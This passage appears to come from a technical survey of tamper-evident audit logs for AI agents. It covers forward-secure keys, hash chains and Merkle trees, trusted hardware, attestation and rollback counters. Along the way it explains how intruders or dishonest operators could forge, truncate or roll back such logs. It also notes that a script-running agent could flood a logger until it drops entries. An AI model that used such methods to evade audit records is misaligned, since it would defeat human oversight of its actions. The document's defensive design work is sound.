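An intruder who finds the recorder's signing key on the host can sign a false log head. Forward-secure authentication, which Schneier and Kelsey's design used, limits the damage by changing the key after every entry.

In the simplest version, the recorder and an auditor start with the same secret key, K_1. The recorder uses K_1 to compute a message authentication code, or tag, for entry 1. It then hashes K_1 to get K_2, overwrites K_1, and repeats the process for every entry. The intruder who arrives after entry 5,250 finds only K_5251, which is enough to forge all later entries. But forging entry 4,217 requires K_4217, which the intruder could get only by reversing the hash function 1,034 times. The auditor, who still has K_1, can calculate every key and check every tag.

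The cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee named this property forward integrity in the late 1990s, around the time Schneier and Kelsey published their design. The model assumes that the logging machine is honest until an attacker takes it over. Crosby and Wallach consider that assumption too generous and treat the logger as untrusted from the start. Which assumption suits an agent's audit record depends on who might tamper with it. Changing keys is a good defence against an intruder who arrives late, but an operator who was dishonest from the first entry, or who kept a copy of K_1, can produce valid tags for any history. The auditor can do the same, because the key is shared. Yağız and colleagues mention later schemes that use forward-secure signatures, so that a checker needs no secret, but signing takes more computation than hashing.

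The scheme also requires old keys to disappear completely, which is hard to ensure. In *Sealing the Window*, Mishra and Sekar describe several precautions in their logging system, such as locking the keys into memory so that the computer never writes them to disk. They concede that Linux may occasionally move a locked page without clearing the old location, and that compiled code may leave a key on the stack, a working area of memory. They consider both risks minor. A snapshot of the whole machine is a more serious problem. If the cloud provider saved one at entry 4,000, it contains K_4001, and anyone who restores it can sign a new version of everything that followed. Overwriting keys in memory doesn't prevent this, so the keys also need hardware protection.

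Single-use keys don't stop an intruder from cutting off the end of the log, because every remaining entry still has a valid tag. *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (2019) describes the usual remedy, one aggregate tag covering all entries so far. If the recorder updates this tag after each entry and keeps no earlier version, an intruder can't produce the aggregate tag for a shorter log.

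The paper also discusses the crash attack, in which an intruder makes missing entries look like the result of an ordinary system failure. It credits Blass and Noubir with showing that every secure logging system of the time was vulnerable to it. Their design, SLiC, encrypts the entries and shuffles their positions in the file so an attacker can't tell which are the most recent.

### The race to erase a break-in

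A key protects a log entry only after the recorder has applied it to that entry. *Logging to the Danger Zone* (Paccagnella, Liao and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack in the interval before that happens. Ordinary audit software queues each event in memory and processes it a little later. An intruder who gains root access during this delay can remove the queued events that describe the break-in before they are cryptographically protected.

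According to Mishra and Sekar, events stay in the operating system's buffers for a few hundred milliseconds, which is long enough for a fast attack. They tested working exploits for 15 recent Linux vulnerabilities that give an ordinary user root access, and the three fastest took 8 to 15 milliseconds to gain access and stop the logger.

Paccagnella and colleagues responded with KennyLoggings, which computes a tag inside the operating-system kernel as each event occurs and then replaces the key. By the time the exploit succeeds, its own system calls already have tags that the intruder can't forge. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* that KennyLoggings stores its tags unencrypted beside the entries, so an intruder can still cut the log back to an earlier point and restore the tag that was valid there. A later system, QuickLog2, prevents this by keeping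 only one aggregate tag for a whole batch, but if the final tag is wrong, the auditor can't tell which entry changed.

Zhao and colleagues built Nitro to combine the two approaches. After each entry, Nitro derives a new state, a new key and a mask from its current secret state. It computes the entry's tag and merges it into a running aggregate with XOR, which combines two values bit by bit. Now and then it encrypts the aggregate with the mask, writes the result to storage and discards the mask. An intruder who finds an old encrypted aggregate can't recover the original and so can't restore it. The auditor knows the starting state, so they can recalculate every mask and find the last stored aggregate that still matches the log. Every entry up to that point is genuine.

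Nitro runs in eBPF, so an administrator can install it without modifying the kernel. Each processor core signs its own entries with its own key, so cores don't have to wait for a shared key. On the 36-core test machine, all the keys and states took up about 1.2 kilobytes, compared with 3.2 megabytes of prepared keys in KennyLoggings, so an attacker has less to extract from memory. Nitro also shrinks the entries, which averaged 24 bytes in a simulated mail server, compared with 850 bytes for auditd.

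Zhao and colleagues report that Nitro performed 10 to 25 times better than earlier systems in stress tests, and 2 to 10 times better with everyday software such as a web browser. The difference in lost entries matters at least as much for an audit. Under the heaviest load, QuickLog2 lost 31% of its log data while the machine compiled the Linux kernel and 98% in a program that repeatedly read and wrote data. Nitro lost between zero and 2.2%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the 31% to 98% loss to "other logging systems", but the range comes from QuickLog2 alone. They never ran KennyLoggings, and eAudit, a fast logger without cryptography, lost less than 5%. One reason to trust the comparison is that Viet Tung Hoang helped design both QuickLog2 and Nitro, and so had little motive to make the older system look bad.

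Mishra and Sekar ran KennyLoggings and found that it and QuickLog2 made programs 6 to 10 times slower, even with a single active core. The original publications had reported overheads of around 10%, which Mishra and Sekar could reproduce only with much lighter workloads, including one that produced 4,000 events a second. They also found that losing a single entry makes every later check fail in both older systems, because the key advances by one step per entry and the recorder and auditor end up using different keys. In their own system, WinSeal, the entry's sequence number determines the key, so entries after a gap remain verifiable. With all its protections active, WinSeal slowed the test programs by 15%.

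These speeds matter for a recorder in the kernel, which may have to handle hundreds of thousands of events a second, but they hardly matter for a gateway that logs one tool call a second. Mishra and Sekar warn that a user without special privileges can try to overload the system until it drops entries, and an agent that can run scripts could do the same.

A gateway can win the race more easily. It can write and tag the intent record, replace the key, and only then forward the command. If that command gives an intruder control of the host, its record already has a tag that the intruder can't forge, though the intruder can still delete the record.

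### What each layer cost and caught

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their recorder, the Agent Flight Recorder, in five versions, each adding one feature to the previous one. To measure speed and storage, they recorded 10,000 synthetic agent actions with each version and repeated this 30 times. To measure detection, they tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions: eight spread through the log and the last two entries.

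| Version | What it adds | Median time per entry | 99th-percentile time | Bytes per entry | Edits and deletions detected | Reorderings detected | Forks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Plain JSON log | 20.3 µs | 0.03 ms | 272 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Schema | Eight fields in deterministic CBOR | 6.0 µs | 0.01 ms | 476 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Chain | Hash of the preceding entry | 48.2 µs | 0.08 ms | 477 | 90% | 100% | 0% |
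| Merkle | A tree and an epoch root for every 100 entries | 48.8 µs | 4.1 ms | 512 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Full | Epoch roots on a public blockchain | 47.6 µs | 30.0 ms | 512 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Bindschaedler and colleagues' full system adds 27 microseconds and 240 bytes per event compared with the plain log. Their summary says that it "adds" about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, but those figures are totals that include the plain log. Most of the extra storage comes from the eight fields rather than the cryptography, and most of the extra time comes from the hash chain. Even the total time is negligible for an agent that makes one call a second.

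Once every 100 entries, the recorder takes longer (the 4 and 30 milliseconds in the table) because it has to build the tree and, in the full version, sign a blockchain transaction. Bindschaedler and colleagues expect a production system to submit the transaction in the background.

The chain missed the edit at one of the ten tested positions, the last entry. An edit to any earlier entry conflicts with the hash stored in the next entry, but no entry follows the last one. The 90% detection rate depends on which positions were tested, and with a test at every position, the chain would have missed only one edit in 10,000. Neither rate is a good measure of the danger, because an intruder is especially likely to want to change the last entry. The Merkle version detected this edit too because the recorder had already sealed the last entry's hash in its epoch's tree.

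Only versions with outside publication detected a fork, a form of equivocation in which the two histories share a beginning. Each history has an unbroken chain, correct trees and matching epoch roots, so a checker with only one of them cannot detect the fork, however good the cryptography. Bindschaedler and colleagues could detect the forks only by comparing each second history with the roots they had published for the first.

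### The conditions behind the 100 percent

The detection rates apply to a forger who alters the log without recomputing the hashes to match. In the tests of single logs, the injected change broke a link or conflicted with a sealed hash, which the verifier detected. An intruder with root access would also rebuild the chain, the trees and the epoch roots, which takes a fraction of a second for a log of this size. If every hash is on the host, the Merkle version's detection rate against that intruder is zero.

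Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge the condition, saying that the rates apply under their stated evidence model and that detecting a cut at the end of the log after a compromise requires copies off the host. However, their threat model requires only one of three things: that the published roots survive, that nobody has compromised the verifier's keys and any outside watchers, or that a copy of the log exists elsewhere. The second is not enough on its own, because a verifier whose keys are safe still cannot detect a rebuilt log if there is no earlier root or copy to compare it with.

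How much an auditor can establish about the database agent therefore depends on what survived outside. Suppose the intruder rewrites entry 4,217 and rebuilds everything after it. An outsider who kept all 52 epoch roots will find that the first 42 match and R_42 does not, so the change is somewhere in entries 4,201 to 4,300. An outsider who kept only the latest root can tell that the history has changed but not where. Neither can recover the original entry without a copy of it. If nobody outside kept anything, the rewritten log passes every check.

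The tests also did not cover unfinished epochs. The log's 10,000 entries divided exactly into 100 epochs, so every entry was in a sealed tree. In the example, entries 5,201 to 5,250 have chain links but no root, so the intruder can rewrite or delete all 50 without contradicting any published value. Forward-secure tags would reveal forged entries here, and an aggregate tag would reveal missing ones, so both complement the trees.

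All these methods protect what the recorder wrote, whether or not it was true. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which an agent's harness (the software running the agent) kept a hash-chained log about itself. The experimenters introduced 28 omissions and fabrications. Checking the chain revealed none of them, while a log kept outside the harness revealed them all.

### Keeping the contents private

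An outsider who holds a log head learns almost nothing about the entries, because it is a 32-byte value that covers thousands of records. The hash of a single payload is more revealing. If a database has 300 tables, anyone with the bare hash of a deletion command can hash all 300 possible commands and see which one matches. Longer lists of possibilities offer little protection. A computer that tries ten million hashes a second would get through all ten billion ten-digit telephone numbers in about 17 minutes. This matters for logging formats such as Sharif's, which records hashes of inputs and outputs to protect personal data.

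The recorder can prevent guessing by adding a secret random value, such as 32 random bytes, to the payload before hashing it. The company stores this value with the payload and reveals both to an auditor. Until then, nobody can test a guess at the payload without also guessing the random value. The company still can't substitute another payload later, because it would have to find a second combination with the same hash.

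Hashing an encrypted payload also prevents guessing, but the recorder needs a suitable cipher. With some common ciphers, a dishonest operator can prepare a single encrypted text that decrypts to different contents under different keys.

Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the payloads, but their records contain hashes of the unencrypted text, and they don't describe adding a random value before hashing. A record and its proof therefore hide the event's content only if the payload is hard to predict, although the paper says they reveal nothing about it. An insider who knew most of the fields in entry 4,217 could confirm a guess about the rest. The records also show the tool's name and the time in plain text, so anyone who receives them can see when the agent used the database.

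### Disclosing and erasing single entries

An auditor investigating three actions out of a thousand shouldn't need to read the other 997. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore give every entry its own encryption key. They derive an epoch key from a master secret and the epoch's identifier, then derive each entry's key from the epoch key and the entry's identifier. The derivation can't be reversed, so someone with one entry's key can't work out the epoch key or the keys of other entries.

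To disclose entry 4,217, the company sends the auditor the entry's encrypted payload, key and record, along with an inclusion proof. The auditor decrypts the payload, checks that its hash matches the one in the record, and follows the proof up to the published root. If both checks succeed, the auditor knows this is the text the recorder committed to at the time.

If a court orders the company to hand over an epoch key, the recipient can read all 100 entries in that epoch. With the master secret, they can read the whole log. An intruder who finds the master secret on the host can do the same, including for entries written long before the break-in. The company can reduce this risk by keeping the master secret elsewhere and giving the recorder one epoch key at a time. Auditors still rely on the company's cooperation, because it can refuse to disclose an entry or claim to have lost the payload.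 The auditor would then know that the entry exists, but not what it contains.

Selective disclosure also lets the company withhold entries that the auditor doesn't know to request. If the auditor asks for every destructive command, the company might supply two and leave out a third. Crosby and Wallach's tree can prevent this with a method they call Merkle aggregation. The recorder flags certain entries, and each point in the tree has the flag if anything below it does. The hashes include the flags, so nobody can change a flag later without changing the root. The company can then omit only unflagged branches from its answer, and the auditor can check that the list is complete. The company must decide in advance what to flag, and the method works only if the recorder flags entries correctly.

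Encryption also offers a way to erase personal data without breaking the log. *aiAuthZ* describes a system that clears the encrypted payloads once their retention period ends, but never deletes a row. It marks the rows as redacted and records the redaction in a new chain entry. The chain still passes every check because it covers hashes of the content and the decisions, not the encrypted payloads. An auditor can confirm that the agent made a call and that the system allowed it, but not what the call contained.

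If a company wants to erase entries by destroying their keys, it also has to destroy every secret that could recreate those keys. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that deleting an entry's key achieves nothing while the epoch key exists, because the entry's key can be calculated from it again. Under their formula, anyone with the master secret can also recreate the epoch key. Erasing one customer's data would therefore mean destroying the master secret and saving separate keys for everything the company wants to keep. Independent random keys would be simpler. At 32 bytes each, the keys for all 5,250 entries would take up 168 kilobytes, and the company could destroy any one without affecting the others.

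Destroying a key does not remove copies of it in old backups or text that an auditor has already decrypted. The record also remains, with its time, tool name and payload hash. If the hash was computed without a secret random value, someone could use it to confirm a guess about the erased data. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore do not claim that erasing keys satisfies European data protection law. They say compliance depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining metadata can be linked to a person.

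## Running the recorder in trusted hardware

So far, the recorder in the example has been an ordinary program on the agent's host, where an intruder or the operator can access its keys. Trusted hardware can put the keys, and sometimes the whole recorder, out of their reach. Products differ in what they protect and from whom.

### Chips, enclaves and confidential machines

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security chip, present in many computers, that creates keys and never releases the private ones. It also keeps a running hash of the software the machine loaded at startup. If the recorder's signing key is in the TPM, a thief who copies the disk can't use the key to sign anything. But the recorder still runs under the ordinary operating system, and the chip signs for any program with permission to use the key. The intruder in the example doesn't need to steal the key, because root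 access is enough to request signatures on false log heads.

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect part of a single program, called the enclave. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and stops the operating system from reading or changing it, so a recorder in an enclave can keep signing correctly after an intruder takes over the host. Paccagnella, Datta and colleagues (2020) used trusted hardware of this kind in Custos, which detects tampering in system logs. An enclave can be small enough for outsiders to review, but it has no disk or network connection of its own, so every entry reaches it through the operating system, which the intruder controls.

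In a confidential virtual machine, the processor protects the whole machine, including its operating system. The two main designs for servers are AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain that the processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key never held by the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines on a host. The processor also detects when the hypervisor tries to swap the virtual machine's memory pages or replay old ones. These protections keep out other customers and the cloud provider's administrators. However, the provider usually houses the hardware too, so customers who don't trust it to run the hypervisor still have to trust it not to attack the chips physically.

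Trusted hardware protects the recorder only from interference from outside the guest. If the company that runs the agent can log in to the guest as an administrator, it has as much power over the recorder as it would on an ordinary machine. An auditor should therefore insist on a guest that allows no logins and no new software, and then check that this guest is the one running.

A confidential GPU extends the protection to the processor that runs the model. The GPU and the confidential virtual machine authenticate each other and encrypt the data that passes between them, which hides the model and its outputs from the host. This can help show which model proposed a deletion, but it does little to protect the record of what the agent's tools then did.

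### Storage that only accepts new entries

Another approach leaves the recorder on the host and quickly moves each entry to storage that the host can't rewrite. *HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022) describes a device built from a $60 development board and $60 of storage and connected by USB. The device appends each new entry and gives the host no command to change or delete old ones. When its storage is almost full, it refuses new entries, and the host pauses any program that would generate more. An intruder therefore can't push out old entries by flooding the device.

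HardLog handles events according to their risk. Before a program can start another program or change its permissions, the host waits for the device to confirm that it has received every outstanding entry. For routine events, such as reading a file, the program continues while the entry waits in a buffer. The longest possible wait is

d = 2t + c,

where t is the time needed to send a full buffer and c is a small allowance for interrupting other work. The factor of two covers an entry that arrives just after a transfer has begun and has to wait for the next one. With a buffer of 1 megabyte, t was about 6 milliseconds and the longest measured wait was under 15. With 10 megabytes, the longest wait was 83 milliseconds. HardLog slowed a range of everyday programs by 6.3% on average.

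Ahmad and colleagues considered 15 milliseconds safe because the attacks they examined took hundreds of milliseconds. All three researchers later worked with Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues on *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability* (2023), which reports that even a simple attack needed only about 5 milliseconds to overwrite data in memory. The exploits that Mishra and Sekar timed at 8 to 15 milliseconds also suggest that the original margin was too small.

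The newer system, OmniLog, uses a monitor that runs with more privileges than the operating system. The monitor copies every entry into protected memory before the event can go ahead, then saves it to a drive that the operating system can't reach. It also intercepts shutdowns to save any remaining entries. OmniLog slowed programs by 3.2% on an Arm machine and 3.6% on an Intel machine while logging every system call. That coverage matters because common audit rules miss most of the system calls that exploits make. Gandhi and colleagues compared 164 published exploits with seven common rule sets and found that even the best set would have logged an average of only 15.4% of each exploit's calls.

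Zhao and colleagues object that these systems need specialised hardware and are therefore impractical on general-purpose machines or in the cloud. The objection is fair for HardLog, because a cloud customer can't plug in a USB device and the prototype code that Ahmad and colleagues published has been read-only since its owner archived it in August 2025. It is less fair for OmniLog, which ran on standard processors with a second drive. In the cloud, though, the provider controls the privileged layer that OmniLog's monitor would occupy.

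Neither system is strictly write-once, because a remote administrator can delete old entries to free space. Both designs assume that this administrator is honest. In a dispute, the log would be convincing only if someone other than the operator, such as the auditor, held the key that authorises deletions. True write-once media avoid this problem. Ahmad and colleagues tested a write-once memory card that took 24 milliseconds to store a megabyte, four times as long as their own device. That is too slow for a recorder in the operating-system kernel but easily fast enough for a gateway that handles one call a second. However, somebody has to replace the card when it is full and might lose the old one.

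HardLog and OmniLog both rely on the operating system to write log entries, so neither can guarantee that entries written after an attacker takes over the operating system are trustworthy. A gateway running in its own confidential virtual machine does not depend on the agent's host to write entries.

| Option | What it protects | Whom it keeps out | Who could still falsify the log |
|---|---|---|---|
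| TPM chip | Keys and a record of the start-up software | A thief who copies the disk | An intruder with root access, by requesting signatures |
| SGX enclave | Part of one program | The host's operating system and administrators | Whoever controls what reaches the enclave |
| Confidential virtual machine | A whole guest, including its operating system | The hypervisor and the cloud provider's administrators | Anyone with administrator rights inside the guest |
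| Confidential GPU | The model, its inputs and its outputs | The hypervisor and the cloud provider's administrators | Whoever controls the recorder or the tools |
| HardLog | Entries that have reached the device | An intruder who controls the operating system | The holder of the device's administrator key |
| OmniLog | Entries from just before each event happens | An intruder who controls the operating system | Whoever installs or administers the monitor |

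### Attestation, step by step

Suppose the company moves its gateway, including the recorder, into a confidential virtual machine on an AMD server. An auditor wants evidence that the genuine recorder signs the log.

The process begins with a measurement. As the guest starts, the AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip, hashes the guest's initial contents. This hash doesn't cover programs that the guest loads later, so each program has to measure the next one before starting it. A TPM, or a software version of one inside the guest, combines these measurements in a register:

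new value = H(old value || hash of the next program).

Software can extend the register in this way but can't set it to a value of its choice, so a malicious program that loads later can't erase its own measurement.

When the guest requests a report, the secure processor signs one containing the measurement of the guest's initial contents. The signing key derives from secrets that the manufacturer fixed in the chip, and the guest has no access to it. A modified recorder therefore can't sign a report with the genuine recorder's measurement. The report also has a 64-byte field for data the guest supplies.

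The auditor uses this field to check that the report is new. The auditor sends the guest a fresh random number, called a nonce, before the guest requests the report, and the nonce must appear in the field. Without the nonce, the operator could save a valid report on Monday, replace the recorder on Tuesday and keep presenting Monday's report.

Next, the auditor has to check that the signature came from a real AMD chip. AMD certifies the chip's key with an intermediate key, and certifies the intermediate key with a root key that the auditor already has. The auditor checks each signature up to the root, then compares the measurement with the value expected for the genuine recorder. Ideally, the auditor calculates this value independently from the recorder's source code, using a build process that always produces the same bytes. If the auditor accepts a value from the operator instead, a match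 shows only that the operator is running the program it chose.

These checks identify the program but not the key that signs the log. An operator could run a genuine recorder, forward its valid report and give the auditor a different public key, keeping the matching private key on a laptop. To prevent this, the recorder creates its signing key inside the guest and places a 32-byte hash of the public key in the report beside the 32-byte nonce. The auditor hashes the public key they received and compares the result with the hash in the report. If they match, any log head with a valid signature from that key came from the attested recorder, provided the recorder never reveals the private key.

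Years later, someone who examines entry 4,217 will need the same evidence, so the auditor should keep the report, the nonce and the certificates with the log heads. If the recorder creates a new key after each restart, each key needs its own report.

Intel's TDX follows much the same procedure with different names and formats. Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) point out in *TrustMee* that these differences create a risk for the verifier, the software that checks reports. The verifier needs separate code for each platform, and that code has to read data that an attacker may have written. A bug in one platform's code can compromise the checks for all of them. TrustMee runs each platform's code in a sandbox. In its faster configuration, this added less than 3 milliseconds to the check of an SEV-SNP report.

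### What a valid report leaves open

A measurement shows which program started, but not whether that program is correct or secure. If the recorder has a bug that drops every tenth entry, the report will still be valid even though the log is incomplete. Asad and colleagues note that attestation would also accurately report the measurement of a guest with a back door. An attacker may also exploit a flaw in the recorder after it starts, which leaves the original measurement unchanged.

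The report also doesn't show that the recorder's inputs are accurate. The recorder can encrypt its connection to the database so that the host can't alter the replies, but an operator who also runs the database can make it send false ones. The operator could also fake a manager's approval if it comes from a web page the operator controls and the manager hasn't signed it. The time of an entry may be unreliable if the recorder takes it from the host.

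The report also can't show that the agent has no other route to the database. Otsuka and colleagues describe a similar limit in systems that issue identities to running programs. These systems confirm that a trusted process is connected but don't guarantee what it will do next. Attestation can still help close other routes. A key server can release the database password only to a recorder with a valid report, so the agent has to go through the recorder. If the cloud provider shuts the recorder down, which SEV-SNP can't prevent, the agent loses its access as well. But an operator who administers the database can create a second account. To rule that out, an auditor would need the database's own records or control over who can create accounts.

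### Restoring an old state

A recorder must save its state to continue after a restart. It can encrypt this state with a key that the hardware derives from the chip's secrets and the program's measurement, a technique called sealing. Only the same program on the same chip can then read the saved state, and nobody can change it unnoticed. However, sealing doesn't reveal whether the state is the latest one. The processor detects attempts to replay old pages of the guest's memory, but it doesn't protect the disk.

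Suppose the recorder seals its state after every entry, and the cloud provider keeps a copy of the state sealed after entry 4,216. The agent then deletes the customer table, and the recorder logs the deletion as entry 4,217. The provider stops the guest, restores the old copy and restarts it. The recorder decrypts the state, detects no error and logs the agent's next action, a harmless one, as entry 4,217, so the genuine program has signed two different histories with its own key.

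Outside commitments limit this attack. Epoch 42 closes 83 seconds after the deletion, and the recorder then sends the epoch's root to the outside party. If the provider restores the old state after that, the new history will conflict with the root, but if it does so within the 83 seconds, nobody outside has a value that covers entry 4,217. The provider could also start two copies of the recorder from the same saved state and show their logs to different people.

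### Monotonic counters

A monotonic counter is a number in protected hardware that can only increase. The recorder advances it for each new state and seals the new value with that state. When the recorder restarts, it compares the sealed value with the hardware counter. In the example, the restored state contains 4,216 but the counter has reached 4,217, so the recorder refuses to continue.

An ordinary power failure can cause the same mismatch. If the power fails after the recorder advances the counter but before it saves the state, the newest saved state is one step behind, just as it would be after a rollback. The recorder could save the state first, but it would then have to accept a saved state one step ahead of the counter. A hostile host could repeatedly interrupt the recorder between saving the state and advancing the counter, and collect several different versions of the same step.

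Hardware counters can also be slow, and some wear out with heavy use. In the example, advancing the counter once per epoch instead of once per entry would reduce the number of steps from 86,400 a day to 864, but it would leave up to 99 entries open to rollback at any time.

### Trusted logs and TrInc

Chun, Maniatis and colleagues (2007), in *Attested Append-Only Memory*, propose a small trusted module, A2M, that keeps a log of its own. To append a value x at position n, the module stores it and computes a running digest,

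d_n = h(n || x || d_(n-1)),

where h is a hash function. The module has no command for replacing a value. Anyone can look up a position by sending its number and a nonce, and the module returns a signed answer containing the value, the digest and the nonce. If the position is still empty, or the module has discarded its contents to save space, the signed answer says so.

The recorder could append each epoch root to such a log. If the auditor and the customer then both asked for the root of epoch 42, the operator couldn't give them different answers, though it could still have recorded a false root. The auditor and the customer must agree in advance on which module and log to query, because one module can hold several logs. In systems that keep several copies of their data, preventing conflicting answers also reduces the number of copies needed.

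Chun and colleagues distinguish an honest owner whose software has been compromised from a malicious owner. An honest owner can install the trusted module, but when the owner is a suspect, as the operator is here, someone else, such as the hardware manufacturer, has to install it.

A2M needs protected storage for the values it keeps. *TrInc*, by Levin, Douceur and colleagues, reduces the module to little more than a counter and a signing key. To commit to epoch 42, the recorder sends the module the new counter value, 42, and a hash of the epoch root. The module checks that the new value is no lower than the current one, 41. It then signs a statement containing the old value, the new value and the hash, and sets the counter to 42.

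If the operator later asks the module to sign a different root for epoch 42, the statement will show the counter moving from 42 to 42, so anyone who checks it will know it isn't a new commitment. If the operator skips epoch 43, the next statement will show the counter moving from 42 to 44. The auditor can also ask for a statement that leaves the counter unchanged and includes the hash of a nonce. That statement shows the counter's current value, so the operator can't hide the latest epochs by cutting off the end of the log.

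The host can store the log itself, since a missing or altered epoch will conflict with the signed statements. Levin and colleagues note that the module doesn't need to inspect the computer and could connect by USB. The module also stores its last few statements, so a recorder can recover them after losing power.

### Counters kept by a group of machines

A module attached to one computer is of little use to a cloud customer whose virtual machine may restart on another. In ROTE, a research system from 2017, machines in a group store one another's counters inside SGX enclaves. When the recorder advances its counter, it sends the new value to the group and waits for enough confirmations. After a restart, it retrieves the latest value from the group.

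If f machines may be compromised and u may be unreachable, the group needs f + 2u + 1 machines, and the recorder has to wait for f + u + 1 answers. With one of each, that means four machines and three answers. Any two sets of three machines out of four share at least two machines, and at most one of those is compromised, so at least one honest machine that confirmed the last update will also answer after the restart.

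Nimble, from 2023, applies a similar idea to cloud services. A group of small programs in trusted hardware keeps the latest position and hash of each log in memory, while ordinary cloud storage holds the log itself. Because this information is in memory, restoring an old disk can't roll the programs back. If some of them fail, the rest can pass the information to replacements, but if too many fail at once, the service has to stop. A cloud provider that hosts all the programs could cause that by shutting down every machine, so the programs should ideally run in different places.

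### Omega, a complete system for agents

In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) combine most of these parts in Omega, a platform that runs many agents inside one confidential virtual machine. Omega uses AMD's SEV-SNP and a confidential Nvidia H100 GPU. In their threat model, an attacker controls the cloud provider's software, including the hypervisor and the storage.

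Omega splits the guest across three of AMD's hardware-enforced privilege levels. A small monitor runs at level 0, the most privileged. It measures the other components as they start and controls which memory each level can use. Level 1 holds the platform and the orchestrator, which starts the agents, checks their actions and writes the log. The agents and the model run at level 2 and can't access the memory of the two more privileged levels. They also have no direct access to the network or the disk. Every tool call and every message to another agent must go through level 1, where the recorder runs.

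This is close to the arrangement that PunkGo lacks, in which the agent has no other way to act. The orchestrator checks each tool call against a written policy before forwarding it. A policy can limit which tools the agent may call, with what arguments and how many times, or require a user's consent. Because the check runs outside the agent, a malicious instruction that misleads the model can't switch it off. The log also records the policy decisions, so it can include refused calls, which PunkGo leaves out by default.

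Bodea and colleagues tested the policies against five types of attack. Without the policies, 98% of the attempts led to a malicious tool call. With them, none did, although blocking one type depended on the user refusing consent. The researchers wrote the policies for attacks they had designed themselves, so the result shows that Omega enforces suitable rules, but not that companies will think of the right ones. Each check took about 40 milliseconds, less than 2.5% of the model's response time.

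Omega attaches a value from a trusted counter to each entry, encrypts the entry and writes it to the untrusted disk. When it reads an entry back, it checks the encryption and the counter value, so it can detect an old copy. Bodea and colleagues cite ROTE as one source of such a counter, but they don't report separate overhead for the counter or the log. Omega collects entries in memory and writes them in batches. The provider can shut the machine down at any time, which would lose any entries still in memory.

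### Omega's attestation and its costs

Omega divides attestation into two phases because checking the platform, the model and the agent from scratch for every request would be slow. In the first phase, the user verifies the platform and establishes an encrypted connection with it. The user sends a nonce and receives a hardware-signed report that includes the nonce, a hash of the GPU's own report and a hash of the public key Omega uses to set up the connection. In the second phase, which repeats for each later request, Omega measures only the new parts, such as the input, the user's policy and the result, and combines those measurements with stored measurements of the agent and the model.

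| What Omega attests | Average time |
|---|---|
| Platform | 8.3 seconds |
| Model | 15.6 seconds |
| Agent | 1.6 seconds |
| Input and output | About 0.2 seconds |

A complete attestation would take about 25.7 seconds. If Omega can reuse the first three results, a later request takes only the final 0.2 seconds.

Bodea and colleagues also verified the protocol formally with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a mathematical model of a protocol. In their model, an attacker can read, change and drop any message on the network. They used it to prove that a user who accepts the platform's report shares a key with a genuine Omega instance, and that the attacker doesn't know this key. They also proved that if a user accepts the later report, a genuine instance computed the result for that request. Both proofs depend on the hardware's attestation working, and neither covers the orchestrator's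 Python code or the completeness of its log.

The key in the platform report protects the connection with the user. To show the log to an outsider later, a company would need a separate log-signing key bound to the report, which Bodea and colleagues don't describe. The connection's secret key can't replace the log-signing key, because the user holds it too.

In tests on web tasks, an agent's turns took on average 7% longer in Omega than in ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than in containers, a lighter form of isolation without hardware protection. Omega was 5% to 20% faster than a design that gives every agent a separate confidential virtual machine, and it started an agent in about a tenth of a second, compared with 18 seconds in that design. The turn times exclude the time Omega spends calculating measurements, so a user who wanted attestation for every request would wait longer.

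The prototype in these tests ran without the isolation between privilege levels and without the measured start-up. Bodea and colleagues estimated the added delay by timing a switch between levels, which took about 0.01 milliseconds. At four switches per turn, plus six at the start, the longest task of 31 turns would need 130 switches, or 1.3 milliseconds. The estimate of the delay is therefore credible, but the tests can't show that the isolation would hold, because an agent that broke out of the prototype's software sandbox would not have met the hardware barrier that should protect the policy check and the log.

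Omega's threat model also excludes physical attacks and side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from effects such as timing or memory use. Researchers have demonstrated both against this kind of hardware. A company that relies on Omega to keep out its cloud provider still has to trust the people with physical access to the running server.

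## Keeping copies, witnesses and independent observations

Someone with physical access to a server may be able to take over even a recorder in trusted hardware, so an auditor also needs evidence from elsewhere. Engineers use "redundancy" for several arrangements that solve different problems. A copy of the log protects against loss. A witness, which signs a log head only if it extends the last one it signed, protects against equivocation, which means showing different versions of the log to different people. An independent observation, from someone who saw the action without relying on the recorder, can expose a false entry.

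Copies, witnesses and independent observations can't substitute for one another. If the recorder wrote in entry 4,217 that a manager had approved the deletion, though nobody had, ten copies of the log would all contain the same false approval. Asking the manager would be more useful than making another copy. Brömme similarly warns that a compromised logging system could suppress the real message and anchor a harmless substitute.

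### How many copies are enough

An auditor who has a log head from an outside source can restore the whole log from one intact copy. The auditor hashes every available copy and keeps the one that matches the log head, even if all the others differ from it. If up to f holders might lose or alter their copies, the company needs f + 1 copies. Without an outside log head, the auditor would have to trust the majority, which takes 2f + 1 copies. For two unreliable holders, the company needs three copies with an outside log head and five without one.

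A useful copy includes the payloads and any random values the recorder added before hashing. A holder can store the payloads encrypted, but then somebody must also keep copies of the decryption keys.

Hicks argues that someone other than the operator must store a log because people may need it after the operator has closed down. For example, Valsorda (2026) reports in *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2* that a public log of website certificates shut down in January 2026 with 100% uptime, and that its archive is available as a torrent, which anyone can download and share. A company could share an agent's log this way only if it encrypted the contents well.

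Agreement is harder than storage. A company may want a group of machines to maintain the log jointly so that no single machine decides which entry comes next. If f of the n machines are dishonest, the group can't wait for more than n − f answers, because the dishonest machines may never reply. Any two sets of n − f machines share at least n − 2f members. A dishonest member can tell each set something different, so the overlap has to include an honest one:

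n − 2f ≥ f + 1, so n ≥ 3f + 1.
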